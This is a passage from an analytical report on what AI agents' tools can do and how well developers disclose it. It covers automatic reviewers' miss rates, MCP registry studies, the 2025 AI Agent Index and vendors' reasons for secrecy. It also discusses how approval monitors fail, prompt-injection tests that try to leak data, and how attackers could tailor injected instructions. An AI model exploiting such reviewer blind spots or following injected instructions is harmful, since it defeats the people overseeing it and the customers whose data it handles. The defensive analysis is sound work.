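Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of harmful calls, and each miss is independent of the others. It catches any one call with probability 0.95 and all of 20 such calls with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

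1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. At a miss rate of 17%, it would be 98%. The 20 calls might occur over many months. Within one session, a limit of three blocks in a row helps, because an agent that made only harmful calls would have a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting one through before the program stopped it.

An automatic reviewer's misses are unlikely to be independent in practice. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A single vague instruction can therefore lead the reviewer to misjudge every call that follows from it.

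Suppose the reviewer misreads one situation in ten, missing half of all harmful calls in those situations and none elsewhere. Its average miss rate is still 5%. If all 20 calls belong to the same situation, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 64% to about 10%, but when that happens, about ten get through. The expected number of misses is one in both cases. Correlated errors make failures rarer but larger, which is worse for the shop if it could absorb one bad refund but not ten in a night.

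A second check helps less if it fails on the same calls as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those. If their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a typical tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A limit that works differently, such as a sandbox without a network connection, is less likely to fail on the same calls.

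### Approvals for the support agent

A reviewer like Claude Code's compares each call with the user's request, so when that request comes from a stranger, it has the same difficulty as Progent and PAuth. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer service agent must not let any one user's intentions determine its permissions. The reviewer would have to judge each call against the shop's standing instructions instead of the customer's email.

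The shop also has to decide what happens when nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. In that case, current versions of Claude Code refuse calls that need approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve them. Anthropic's platform for building agents lets built-in tools run without approval by default but requires approval for tools from MCP servers, so that a tool the server adds later doesn't run unnoticed. Under these defaults, a harmless parcel lookup may need approval while a built-in tool that can do more damage runs without it.

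If the agent handles 1,000 messages a week, 80 of them about refunds, a prompt for every reply and refund would give the staff 1,080 decisions a week, and they would soon stop reading the prompts. Suppose 60 of the refunds fall within the fixed limit of the database's refund function. The shop could let those and routine replies through without approval, and hold the other 20 refunds until morning. That leaves four decisions per working day, few enough for an employee to open each order and check whether the parcel arrived. The prompt should take the amount and the delivery record directly from the database, because a summary written by the agent could repeat whatever the customer told it.

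## What outsiders can find out about an agent's tools

The shop's owner can check which credentials her support agent holds, but her customers can't, even though the agent handles their addresses and refunds. Researchers and regulators can't check this for most agents either. The claim that developers rarely disclose tool access combines several claims that need separate evidence. For example, a developer can announce that an agent works with email without saying whether it may write to any address, whether it asks before sending, what its scripts can reach or how it performed under attack.

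Outsiders can look in registries, which list tools that developers have published for anyone's agent to use, and in the documentation that companies publish about their finished products.

### Counting public tools

UK AISI published a study of the registries in March 2026. It searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. It removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred. It then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard entries that weren't MCP servers, and kept only servers whose descriptions clearly defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

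The same model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, the study added monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main sites for JavaScript and Python packages.

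Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although they make up only 36% of published tools. Much of the rise came from a few popular servers that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

UK AISI's summary of the study gives the starting share as 24%, but the paper gives 27% in its abstract, results and conclusion, so 27% is the better figure to quote. The rise is large with either figure. The summary may be based on an earlier version of the data, since several of its other figures stop in January 2026 and the paper's continue to February. Downloads were also very low at the start, so a small correction could easily move the first month's share by three points.

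The 65% figure describes what installed servers make possible, and is weak evidence of what agents do with them, because the study counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If the shop installed a mail server with four tools for reading and six for sending, moving and deleting, that download would add six action tools to the total, even if the agent only read mail. The study also had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and UK AISI cautions that these data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

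The study examined payments most closely, as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend toward cryptocurrency, where transfers are hard to reverse. The summary's figure of "over 1,200" is lower because it is for January 2026, a month earlier, and growth averaged 31% a month.

Payment servers increased 34-fold, roughly in line with the 36-fold increase in public tools of every kind over the same period. Their number still matters to financial regulators because developers now have many ready-made ways to let an agent spend money.

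Registries can also show that a kind of tool exists before the big vendors offer it. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude four months later, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT four months after that.

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, reports the largest count so far, with 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, gathered from seven directories in May 2026. That is nearly four times UK AISI's total from three months earlier, at least partly because Cohere searched more directories and UK AISI excluded servers without a single star.

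Cohere also found that only 2.6% of these tools, or about 18,000, can carry out a complete work task as listed in the US government's database of occupations. Most of the others handle a smaller piece of work or help to run agents. A count of tools therefore exaggerates how many work tasks agents can complete. It also doesn't measure how much harm they can do, because even a small action, such as deleting a database table, can be harmful.

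### What registries leave out

Suppose a journalist wants to know what the shop's agent can reach, and starts with the registries. She may find the parcel company's MCP server, with one tool for tracking parcels and another for ordering labels. Download counts don't show which companies use a server, so she can't tell whether the shop does. Even if she learned that it does, she wouldn't know whether the shop's token permits only tracking or also ordering labels.

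She won't find the order lookup or the refund tool, because the shop wrote them for its own database and had no reason to publish them. Cohere acknowledges that its data has the same gap, since companies build MCP servers for their own systems and never list them. It thinks the missing servers probably do more back-office work than the listed ones. The unlisted tools also handle customers' records.

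UK AISI's download figures leave out other connections too. Users usually download nothing from npm or PyPI when they add a verified connector inside a chatbot, and many remote servers don't require a download either. An employee could connect the support mailbox to Claude or ChatGPT without adding to any of the counts.

Scanning the internet for live servers can turn up some private ones, such as the open customer management server that Zhou and colleagues found. A well-protected server would have revealed much less.

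A registry entry can also be out of date. UK AISI took each server's tools from the developer's written description and did not run the servers. It recorded the tools once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so the study would not include a deletion tool that a developer added the following week.

The trend toward general-purpose tools makes registries even less informative. These tools, such as browser control, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers were of ones that let agents take actions. A browser tool has the same registry entry whether an agent uses it to read the news or to pay an invoice. UK AISI suggests also tracking published skills, because each describes a particular kind of work. It expects its method to stop working if agents start writing their own tools whenever they need them. AI already helps write most new tools. Of the servers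 created in February 2026, 62% showed signs of AI assistance in their first month, up from 6% in January 2025.

Regulators can use registries to find out which kinds of tools are spreading, but to learn about a particular agent, outsiders have to rely on what its developer publishes.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers had published by the end of 2025 about 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle general tasks without programming by the user. It also had to attract heavy public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Twelve of the agents are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, and five are browser agents.

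Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, on topics such as price, memory, tools, approval steps and safety tests. They used documentation, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They opened accounts to look at some of the interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved. "None found" in a field means they found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that the product lacks the feature.

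They also sent each developer a draft and allowed from 12 December to 11 January for corrections. About 23% replied, but only 4 of 30 made substantive comments. The holidays may explain some of the missing replies.

| Fields | Total | No public information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, all products | 1,350 | 227 | 17% |
| Safety fields, all products | 240 | 135 | 56% |
| Safety fields, 13 enterprise agents | 104 | 69 | 66% |
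| Safety fields, 5 browser agents | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Safety fields, 12 chat agents | 96 | 42 | 44% |

The gaps are concentrated in safety. If both totals count blanks the same way, only 92 of the 1,110 fields outside safety are blank, or about 8%. Developers publish a fair amount about what their products are, but much less about how they limit and test them.

Two of the eight safety fields behind the 56% figure don't measure disclosure of safeguards. One records known incidents, and the entries for products without any read "None found", which may be good news. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported security concerns for only 8 of the 30 agents, so this field could account for as many as 22 of the 135 blanks. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and one of the eight entries describes a cyber espionage campaign that used it. The other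 field covers capability benchmarks, which 21 products don't report. Without these two fields, at least 92 of the remaining 180 entries, or 51%, are still blank.

A blank field is also weak evidence that a safeguard is missing. A company may have a good sandbox and never mention it, or describe it only to paying customers. The AI Agent Index's entry on *Zapier Agents*, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, reports that administrators can control which apps and actions agents may use. The entry credits Zapier itself for this information. Without the company's reply, the field might have been blank even though the controls existed.

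### Naming a tool and disclosing its permissions

Two of the 45 fields directly concern tool access. "Observation space" records what an agent can take in, and "action space" records what it can do. The entries for four products show what developers disclose in practice.

| Product | Type | Observation space | Action space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Chat | Files, shell commands, MCP | Files, shell commands, MCP |
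| Perplexity's Comet | Browser | Web data and the user's input | Actions in the browser |
| Zapier Agents | Enterprise | The user's input, files and applications | Creating and updating records, sending messages, managing files and triggering workflows in connected apps |
| Writer's Action Agent | Enterprise | The internet, the user's request and documents | Connected apps, and answers to the user |

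Both fields are filled in for all four products. That is too few products to give a rate for each product type, but the paper's broader findings are consistent with this. Staufer and colleagues could tell that all five browser agents act by clicking, typing and navigating, and that eight of the 13 enterprise agents work through customer-database connectors and record updates. Across the whole Index, blanks are most common in the fields on safety and on how agents deal with websites and other people. On this evidence, developers usually disclose the broad types of tools their agents have.

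These disclosures give little detail, though. A filled-in field contains 14 words on average. The entry for Claude Code's action space has five, and it covers a command line and any public or private tool that MCP can connect, so there is almost no limit on what the agent could do. Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, including 12 of the 13 enterprise agents. Vendors of these products can list the built-in tools, but the user decides what else the agent can reach.

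The Index has no field for a credential's scopes, so it can't show how many developers publish them. A product's description may not match its scopes, as Zhu and colleagues found with ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which was described as read-only. The description "Works with Gmail" would have been true whether or not the connector's scopes allowed it to delete mail.

Outsiders would need answers to five questions to judge what the support agent can reach, and public information is poorer for the more specific questions.

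| Question | A possible answer for the support agent | Public information about the Index's 30 products |
|---|---|---|
| What types of tools does it have? | A mailbox, a database and a command line | Usually available |
| Which operations do its credentials permit? | Sending mail to any address | Not measured |
| What runs without approval? | Refunds within a fixed limit | Approval steps identified for three command-line and four browser agents, with no overall count |
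| What contains it? | A container without a network connection | A sandbox or virtual machine documented for 9 |
| How did the whole agent perform in safety tests? | A hostile email failed to obtain a stranger's order | No internal results for 25, and third-party testing documented for only 3 |

The containment figure counts every agent with a described sandbox, even if the sandbox is off until the user enables it, as Claude Code's is. Most of the nine agents counted are developer tools or browser agents. The developers of seven of the 13 enterprise agents describe safeguards that customers can choose to set up, but no sandbox. A missing description is more worrying for an agent that runs code than for one that only sends requests to other companies' services, where the credential is the main limit on what the agent can do.

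The AI Agent Index has better information about containment for Action Agent, an enterprise product from Writer. Writer describes an isolated workspace that it destroys after each session, and limits on outgoing network traffic. But the researchers found no internal or external evaluations, so a potential customer can't tell from this information whether anyone has tried to make the agent misuse a connected app.

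Tests of the underlying model can't fully answer that question, because the same model can reach very different things in different products. Staufer and colleagues therefore looked for evaluations of the agent products themselves. They list ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the four products with an agent-specific system card, which is a developer's report on risks and test results.

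Even four may be too high a count. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. The lower count fits the entry for Claude Code better, because its evaluation fields refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that people also use outside Claude Code. That card has a section on agentic misuse and reports an outside test of attacks on tool use. The card is useful evidence about the model, but a reader can't assume that the tests used the tools and default permissions that Claude Code's customers get.

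### Claude Code, Comet and Breeze

Developers that name an agent's tools differ in what they disclose about the limits on those tools, as a comparison of three products shows. HubSpot, which sells customer relationship software, offers Breeze agents that businesses set up from templates.

| | Claude Code | Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tools | Files, shell commands, MCP | Browser actions, MCP | A business's internal databases and tools |
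| Approval | Required for shell commands, file edits and reading outside the starting folder | No approval step found | Required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Containment | Optional sandbox limiting files and network access | None found | Tool permissions and user roles |
| Safety tests | Model's system card, including an outside test | None found | Outside penetration test, without published methods or results |

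Claude Code's entry comes closest to letting an outsider work out what the agent can do. It specifies which actions require approval and where commands may write. But it describes the product at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has since made an automatic reviewer the default, so for many users a model now makes decisions that, according to the entry, a person makes. A single software update can change default permissions, so an accurate description of them can go out of date sooner than a list such as "files, shell commands, MCP", which is still correct a year later.

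When a developer publishes little about an agent, researchers have to guess how it behaves. The AI Agent Index rates Comet's autonomy as four or five out of five, depending on whether it ever stops to ask the user for approval. The researchers couldn't choose between the two ratings because they hadn't come across a case in which it did. A user deciding whether to give Comet access to her email would face the same uncertainty.

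The entry also shows how a short description of a tool can understate an agent's reach. It lists Comet's action space as "Actions in the browser", but under known incidents it cites reports that a hidden interface let Comet run commands on the user's computer. If those reports are right, the agent could have reached files and programs that browser actions normally can't.

Security researchers have filled in some of what Perplexity left out. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* reverse-engineers the product to explain which tools the model can call and how it communicates with the browser. Reverse engineering can reveal exact operations that product pages omit, but it takes considerable skill, and the results may not hold for the next version. It works best on software that runs on the researcher's own computer. The support agent's tools run on the shop's server, so outsiders can't reverse-engineer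 them.

HubSpot publishes more than Perplexity about approval, but whether a tool needs approval depends on how each HubSpot customer sets up its agent. According to HubSpot's developer documentation, the same tool can serve several agents and can also run in automatic workflows. A tool that updates a customer's record might wait for an employee's approval in a chat but run without it when a workflow starts the agent. A list of the tools in HubSpot's Breeze would not show whether approval was required.

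Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze's focus on internal databases as a natural sandbox that limits its effect on the outside world. It does limit some harms, such as an agent making purchases on other companies' websites. It does less to protect privacy, because a business keeps its customers' data in its internal databases. An agent confined to a shop's order table could also still change every order in it.

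The safety information for Breeze consists largely of certifications and compliance with standards, which is typical of enterprise products. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, a page in the company's trust centre, lists three security frameworks for its customer support agent. A buyer can learn from these that HubSpot has a process for managing risks, but not which fields of a customer's record the agent may change. The penetration test, in which an outside firm tries to break into a system, is more useful to her, but without knowing the methods she can't tell whether the testers attacked the agent's tools or only the website around them.

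Public information about both Comet and Breeze has large gaps, but a business that uses Breeze can look up its own settings and require approval for a tool. A Comet user who wants to know what happens before a purchase may have to try making one.

### Products outside the Index

The Index covers publicly available products and excludes limited pre-releases and companies' internal tools, so it can't measure disclosure for most beta products. A preview that is open to the public can qualify. Zapier Agents, for example, reached general availability only in December 2025, the month of the Index's cutoff. But the Index has no entry for an agent offered only to a few hundred selected customers, and that agent's absence from the 227 blanks doesn't mean that its developer disclosed anything.

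The Index also excludes agents built for a single field. It would leave out the shop's agent both because the agent is private and because it does only customer support. If the shop had built it on Zapier's platform, the Index would cover the platform but not the agent. For platforms, the researchers described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. According to the Zapier entry, an agent's actions depend on the permissions of each connected account, so the shop's agent might be able to do far less than the one described. The entry also wouldn't show whether the shop had connected an account with permission to delete everything.

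These exclusions make it hard to say how well developers disclose tool access in general. The 30 products are prominent and publicly available, so their developers have more reason than most to write documentation. The researchers also searched only for sources in English and Mandarin, which may have made some developers seem less open than they are. Staufer and colleagues consider the systems that AI companies use only internally much more opaque than the ones they studied, and outsiders couldn't learn what those agents can reach from any public registry or product page.

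The Index also can't show whether disclosure is improving. Its predecessor, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems as of 2024 and found some public documentation for 70.1% of them, a formal safety policy for 19.4% and external safety testing for 7.5%. Developers were already describing their products more often than they reported on safety. But the earlier edition had broader criteria and included projects by academic groups, which were more likely to answer the researchers' questions. Only nine of its fields remained unchanged in the 2025 edition, so differences between the two editions' percentages could come from the choice of products or questions.

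## Why beta and enterprise products disclose less

The AI Agent Index found more blank safety fields for enterprise agents than for chat agents. If the shop built its support agent on a vendor's platform instead of writing the harness itself, it would be fairly typical for a journalist who asked the vendor what the agent can reach to get no useful answer. The Index left out limited pre-releases, so the claim that beta products also disclose less is based on individual cases.

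Three interview studies from 2026 come close to explaining why these products disclose less, but none asked agent vendors why they don't publish tool permissions. In the table, "documented" means a company's own documents or a dated case show that a condition exists. The claim that the condition explains a vendor's silence is still an inference.

| Explanation | Products | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
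| The customer chooses the tools | Enterprise | Documented |
| The platform and the customer each see only part of the agent | Enterprise | Documented, with some support from interviews |
| Vendors give details to customers, not the public | Enterprise | Documented |
| Certificates stand in for tests of the agent | Enterprise | Interviews show that buyers rely on them; the effect on disclosure is inferred |
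| Tools change faster than their documentation | Beta | Documented and supported by interviews, but not only for betas |
| Preview terms promise little | Beta | Terms documented, effect on disclosure inferred |
| Reporting grew up around models | Both | Documented, effect on disclosure inferred |
| Disclosure helps competitors, creates legal risk and earns little | Both | Interviews with AI vendors in general |
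| Disclosure helps attackers | Both | Inferred |

### The customer chooses the tools

When a company buys ChatGPT for its staff, its workspace administrators decide what the agent can use. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate settings for who may use a connector (OpenAI calls it an app), which of its actions are available, and when ChatGPT asks before acting. Apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, while new ones are generally off in the Enterprise and Edu plans. Administrators can also decide in advance whether to enable all actions later added to an app, only read actions, or none. Some apps don't offer these action settings, so administrators can only allow or refuse the whole app.

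Customers can add tools that the vendor has never seen. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that a company can connect servers that it or someone else built, including some with tools that change data. OpenAI does not verify these servers.

If a workspace had ten optional apps, and each could be off, read-only or fully enabled, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations, so no vendor could publish one list of tools that was right for every customer. But it could publish the operations and scopes of each connector it wrote, and the settings a new customer starts with. Customer choice is therefore a poor reason for leaving out what a vendor's own connector can do. OpenAI already publishes many of its defaults, and Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has a public reference for the MCP servers it hosts.

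A complete list of tools can also reveal very little. Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026) describes a server with only four tools. One searches for a suitable skill, one describes how the skill works, one runs it, and the fourth runs only read-only skills. These tools gave access to roughly 100 skills at launch in July, with thousands more planned. Salesforce chose this design because a model would waste time and context reading thousands of tool descriptions. But someone who saw only the four names wouldn't know that the agent could create users, reset passwords or deploy code. Salesforce names these skills in its announcement, but the number of tools stays the same when skills are added or removed.

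Each call to the Salesforce server runs with the permissions of the person who signed in, so the same four tools give an administrator's agent far more access than a sales assistant's. Only the customer knows whether an administrator or a sales assistant has connected an agent.

### What the platform and the customer each know

Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed enterprise agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that sets it up. The platform can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty among vendors of AI products sold to American state and local governments. Many of these vendors build on another company's model and said they could not disclose details of its training because they had no access to them.

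This is a weak excuse for not disclosing tools, though a strong one for not disclosing training data. A platform wrote its connectors, so it knows which operations they offer, and it also knows what its harness allows without approval. The shop knows which accounts it has connected. Each can therefore describe its own part of the agent, even if neither can describe all of it alone.

The contracts assign responsibility in much the same way. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of its agentic features decide what access and authority to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does. They must also set appropriate limits and review its actions. The shop can do this only if OpenAI has told it what each permission allows, so these terms are a reason to disclose more to customers.

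### Details behind a login

Customers get some information that the public doesn't. Several of ChatGPT's Microsoft connectors, including those for Outlook and Teams, need permissions that a company's Microsoft administrator must grant for the whole organisation. OpenAI's public help pages describe the scopes each connector requires, but for the current permissions OpenAI directs administrators to a screen in their workspace. That screen lists each permission with the ChatGPT actions that depend on it, which is close to what the journalist wanted.

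Some permissions on this screen are for "upcoming" actions, so a company can grant access before the tool that will use it is available. The "Approved" label shows that a permission was part of the last approval completed through ChatGPT. The label can be out of date if the Microsoft administrator has since withdrawn the permission, so the company has to check Microsoft's own records.

A login can keep out prospective buyers as well as journalists. A business comparing two platforms may have to ask both vendors for information that their existing customers can look up. Some vendors also restrict access to what they write for prospective buyers. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed "FactSheets", forms on which vendors answer 23 questions for government buyers, and some of the 39 were not public.

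### Certificates and what buyers want

Government buyers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they often rely on ISO standards or certifications such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects data. No comparable certificate covers how a model behaves. If buyers accept the existing certifications, a vendor has little reason to pay for tests of the agent and publish the results. This last point is an inference, but it fits the Index, where Staufer and colleagues found no compliance standards for 5 of the 30 products and no published safety results for far more.

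Large companies say they want more disclosure. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. About 80% of the executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. The specialists wanted an inventory of their companies' agents and a card for each one. The card would show which tools and other agents the agent connects to, how independently it acts, and evidence that it has no more access than it needs.

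The specialists' "corporate fears", mentioned in the study's subtitle, were that employees would create thousands of agents that nobody monitors, and that agents would inherit their creators' access and so become confused deputies, using that access on behalf of colleagues who have less. These are not fears of disclosure. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits if companies think they need such cards. Their study is reasonable evidence of what buyers ask for, but it can't explain why vendors don't supply it.

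### Tools that arrive before their documentation

In January 2026, Willison asked ChatGPT about air quality in Los Angeles and noticed it using a tool he had never heard of. He then found that ChatGPT could run shell commands directly, where before it had been limited to Python, and that it could install outside packages and download files from the web into its container (Willison, 2026, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*). The upgrade had arrived in the previous few months, and he couldn't find any documentation of it.

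OpenAI did not hide the download tool from its users. When Willison asked ChatGPT about the tool, it described the tool's purpose and arguments, and his own tests confirmed the description. He suspected that he had found a preview, but the same features worked in a free account, so this was not a beta. Slow documentation is therefore a problem for finished products too, and beta status explains less of the delay than it seems to.

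The missing documentation covered safeguards as well as tools. Willison tested whether an injected instruction could make ChatGPT leak private data through the web address of a download, and the tool blocked an address that hadn't already appeared in the conversation. A company deciding whether to let staff paste customer records into ChatGPT would want to know about that check, but at the time it would have had to repeat his test to find out.

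His description soon became outdated too. OpenAI announced a more powerful agent, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July. By the end of August, Willison (2026) was calling it "extraordinarily confusing" and reporting that OpenAI had kept changing it since the announcement. According to a summary of his findings by news.baeke.info (2026), Work's code environment has real internet access, while the ordinary chat seemed to have lost its ability to install packages.

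*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of AI companies, reports that practitioners struggle to keep documentation current as models change quickly, and that some fear documentation will become a compliance exercise.

Developers can still list the tools in a product that changes often. Salesforce put its hosted MCP servers into beta in October 2025 (Salesforce, 2025) and released them fully the following April. According to Salesforce's *Transition from Beta*, the tools and their behaviour stayed the same, but two OAuth scopes replaced four. Administrators also now had to switch the servers on, which Salesforce calls "a deliberate security posture". A tool list from the beta would therefore still have been correct after release, though a description of the permissions would have needed rewriting.

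A customer's access can even change by accident. A fault at OpenAI disabled write actions for some ChatGPT workspace connectors, and administrators could restore them manually until the company fixed it. A fault that gave agents more access would be much harder for a customer to notice, because nothing would stop working.

### What preview terms promise

The companies' terms and documentation differ in how much they tell a customer about tools.

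| Company and product | Connected tools | Default permissions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT workspaces | Administrators choose apps and can add unverified servers | Apps on in Business; new apps generally off in Enterprise and Edu | For apps with the setting, administrators decide what happens to new actions |
| Salesforce, hosted MCP servers | Public reference for its servers; the newer beta has four tools in front of about 100 skills | Off until an administrator enables them, then limited to the user's own permissions | A public guide to what changed after the beta |
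| Google, cloud test products in general | Not specified | Not specified | Possible without notice |

The Google agreement dates from January 2023 and covers test products of every kind, so the lack of detail about agents is unsurprising. Under its terms, Google provides no technical support for these products and does not promise that they meet any certification or standard unless it says so in writing. Customers must protect their own data from the risks of using the products, and most government customers may not use live data without Google's permission. OpenAI offers its beta services "as-is" and gives no warranty that a customer's content will be secure.

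None of these clauses stops a company from publishing what its beta can do. They might make publishing easier, because a vendor that has disclaimed its warranties takes less legal risk by releasing an imperfect list for a beta than for a finished product. Some risk remains, since the disclaimer doesn't bind regulators or people outside the contract, but fear of liability explains the lack of disclosure for betas less well than it first appears to.

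The terms have a clearer effect on what testers can reveal. Google's agreement forbids them to reverse-engineer a test product, except where the law protects their right to, and treats as confidential any information that normally would be. *Google's Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also forbid customers to disclose generated output to a third party without Google's permission, given in writing or in its documentation. If a tester asked a preview agent to list its tools, as Willison did with ChatGPT, the answer would presumably count as generated output, and the restriction, where it applies, would prevent her from publishing it.

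Contracts for finished products don't guarantee notice of new tools either. In its services agreement, OpenAI promises to notify customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do, and gives them a right to terminate, though that right doesn't cover beta features. Giving the agent a new way to send data out isn't a reduction, so the clause wouldn't require notice. It protects customers from losing something they paid for, which was the main worry with ordinary software.

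### Reporting built around models

Most of the well-known examples that AI companies can follow for responsible reporting describe models or datasets. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen kinds of documentation, from model cards to safety cases, and know of nothing comparable for agents apart from the cards in their own Index and its predecessor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) publicly scores the companies behind large general-purpose models, and the average was only 40.69 out of 100, so reporting on models is also far from complete. An enterprise platform that runs on another company's model may have no model of its own to report on.

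Agent developers tend to think of transparency as something for themselves. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organisation who had built systems of several cooperating agents. One thought it was "too early" for broad transparency towards users and wanted developers to see the inner workings first so they could find bugs. Another said developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. The catch-22 is that transparency matters for long-term trust, but early customers want proof that the system works before they ask how it works, and by then they may already depend on it.

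The interviews suggest that limited disclosure comes more from neglect than from concealment. Some participants wanted to tell users more, including one who noted that products come with lists of what they can do but very rarely of what they can't. However, thirteen people at one organisation can't represent the industry, and they mostly discussed how agents reach decisions, not which permissions agents have.

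### Competitors, legal risk and reward

The best evidence of deliberate withholding comes from Kuehnert and colleagues, who interviewed nine people from AI vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors worried that their written answers to a government could become public under freedom-of-information laws and reach a competitor. One called the company's methods "our edge". Legal risk also made vendors cautious, and small firms had fewer lawyers to help them judge it.

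Of the 39 completed FactSheets, 16 earned the top score on a three-point scale for describing the product's purpose and limits, but 22 got the lowest score for training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure but gave no number. Vendors often treated the form as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition of governments behind it publishes many of the answers in a searchable registry.

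One vendor had found that sharing more with state and local governments led to better opportunities, and most vendors supported stricter evaluation, often as a way to stand out. But one agency employee said she and her colleagues wanted to know only how the product solved the problem, not the technical details, so a vendor can't expect to win that sale with a careful list of permission scopes.

These vendors were mostly protecting prompts, fine-tuning and other methods. A connector's permissions are much less of a trade secret, because a competitor can often open an account, connect a test mailbox and read the consent screen. The fear of legal risk applies better to permissions. If a vendor says its product "cannot delete mail", a customer may rely on that, and a later update may make it false. This gives the vendor a reason to prefer a vague claim such as "works with Gmail", which can hardly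 be wrong. No one in the study said this about agents, however.

### Which details would help an attacker

Developers have a legitimate security reason to withhold some details. An attacker who knows a tool's exact name and arguments can write an injected instruction that works the first time. If he also knows which actions run without approval, he can avoid those that would alert someone. A public list of companies that have connected their payment systems would help him choose a target. Staufer and colleagues considered this risk for their Index and answered that they reported only public information about major products. That answer works for researchers, but a vendor deciding whether to publish new details can't use it, because those details aren't public yet.

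Attackers often don't need a published list of tools, though. They can ask the agent, as Willison did, or try requests until one works. The people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant shared working instructions on Telegram. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles include open design, the rule that a protection shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works. ChatGPT's download check seems to meet this standard, because Willison published how it behaves and that knowledge alone doesn't get an attacker's address past it.

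Other protections depend partly on secrecy. If the shop announced that nobody checks refunds under €40, thieves would request refunds just below that limit. They could also find the limit by trial and error, but each attempt would leave a record that an employee might notice. How much a detail helps an attacker is a matter of judgement. For the support agent, a reasonable division might look like this.

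| Detail | Help to an attacker | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Each connector's operations and scopes | Little, since he can test the product himself | The public |
| Default approval settings and sandbox limits | Some | The public, because users can't choose safe settings without them |
| Results of safety tests, without working attacks | Little once the vendor has fixed the flaws | The public |
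| The accounts and permissions one business has connected | Some, for choosing targets | That business, and a regulator investigating it |
| The refund limit and the rules of a fraud filter | A lot | The shop, and a regulator if needed |
| A weakness that nobody has fixed | A lot | The vendor, affected customers who can protect themselves, and regulators |
| Passwords and tokens | Complete access | Only the software that uses them |

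The first three rows cover most of what a buyer, an ordinary user or a researcher would need to compare products. Security is a weak reason for a vendor to withhold that information. It is a much better reason for the shop not to publish its own configuration, and the vendor is also right not to disclose that configuration, because it belongs to the customer.

Sharing details only with customers doesn't always keep them private. Google's confidentiality terms are subject to the US Freedom of Information Act, so what a vendor tells a public agency may become public. A vendor could give agencies the same information about connectors and defaults that it publishes, and save sensitive details for a meeting or a supervised test. Kuehnert and colleagues found that a written form works best as the start of such a conversation. Regulators can ask for more, including the exact settings behind an incident,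 without requiring the vendor to publish them.

The shop's customers are the least able to find out what the agent can access. They have no contract with the platform, cannot log in to its administrator screens, and may not know which platform the shop uses. If the vendor tells only the shop that the agent can search every message in the mailbox, a customer about to email a medical complaint will learn this only if the shop tells her.

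## Formats and laws for disclosing tool access

A usable disclosure has to name an agent's tools and state which operations each one performs, what data the agent can reach, whose identity it uses, what runs without approval, how long logs are kept and when any of this last changed. For example, a customer who is about to email a shop a medical complaint might want to know which messages the shop's agent can search and whether anyone checks its replies. She couldn't learn this from a list such as "mailbox, database, command line". If the shop uses a vendor's platform, each company has to write the part it knows.

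### AgentRiskBOM

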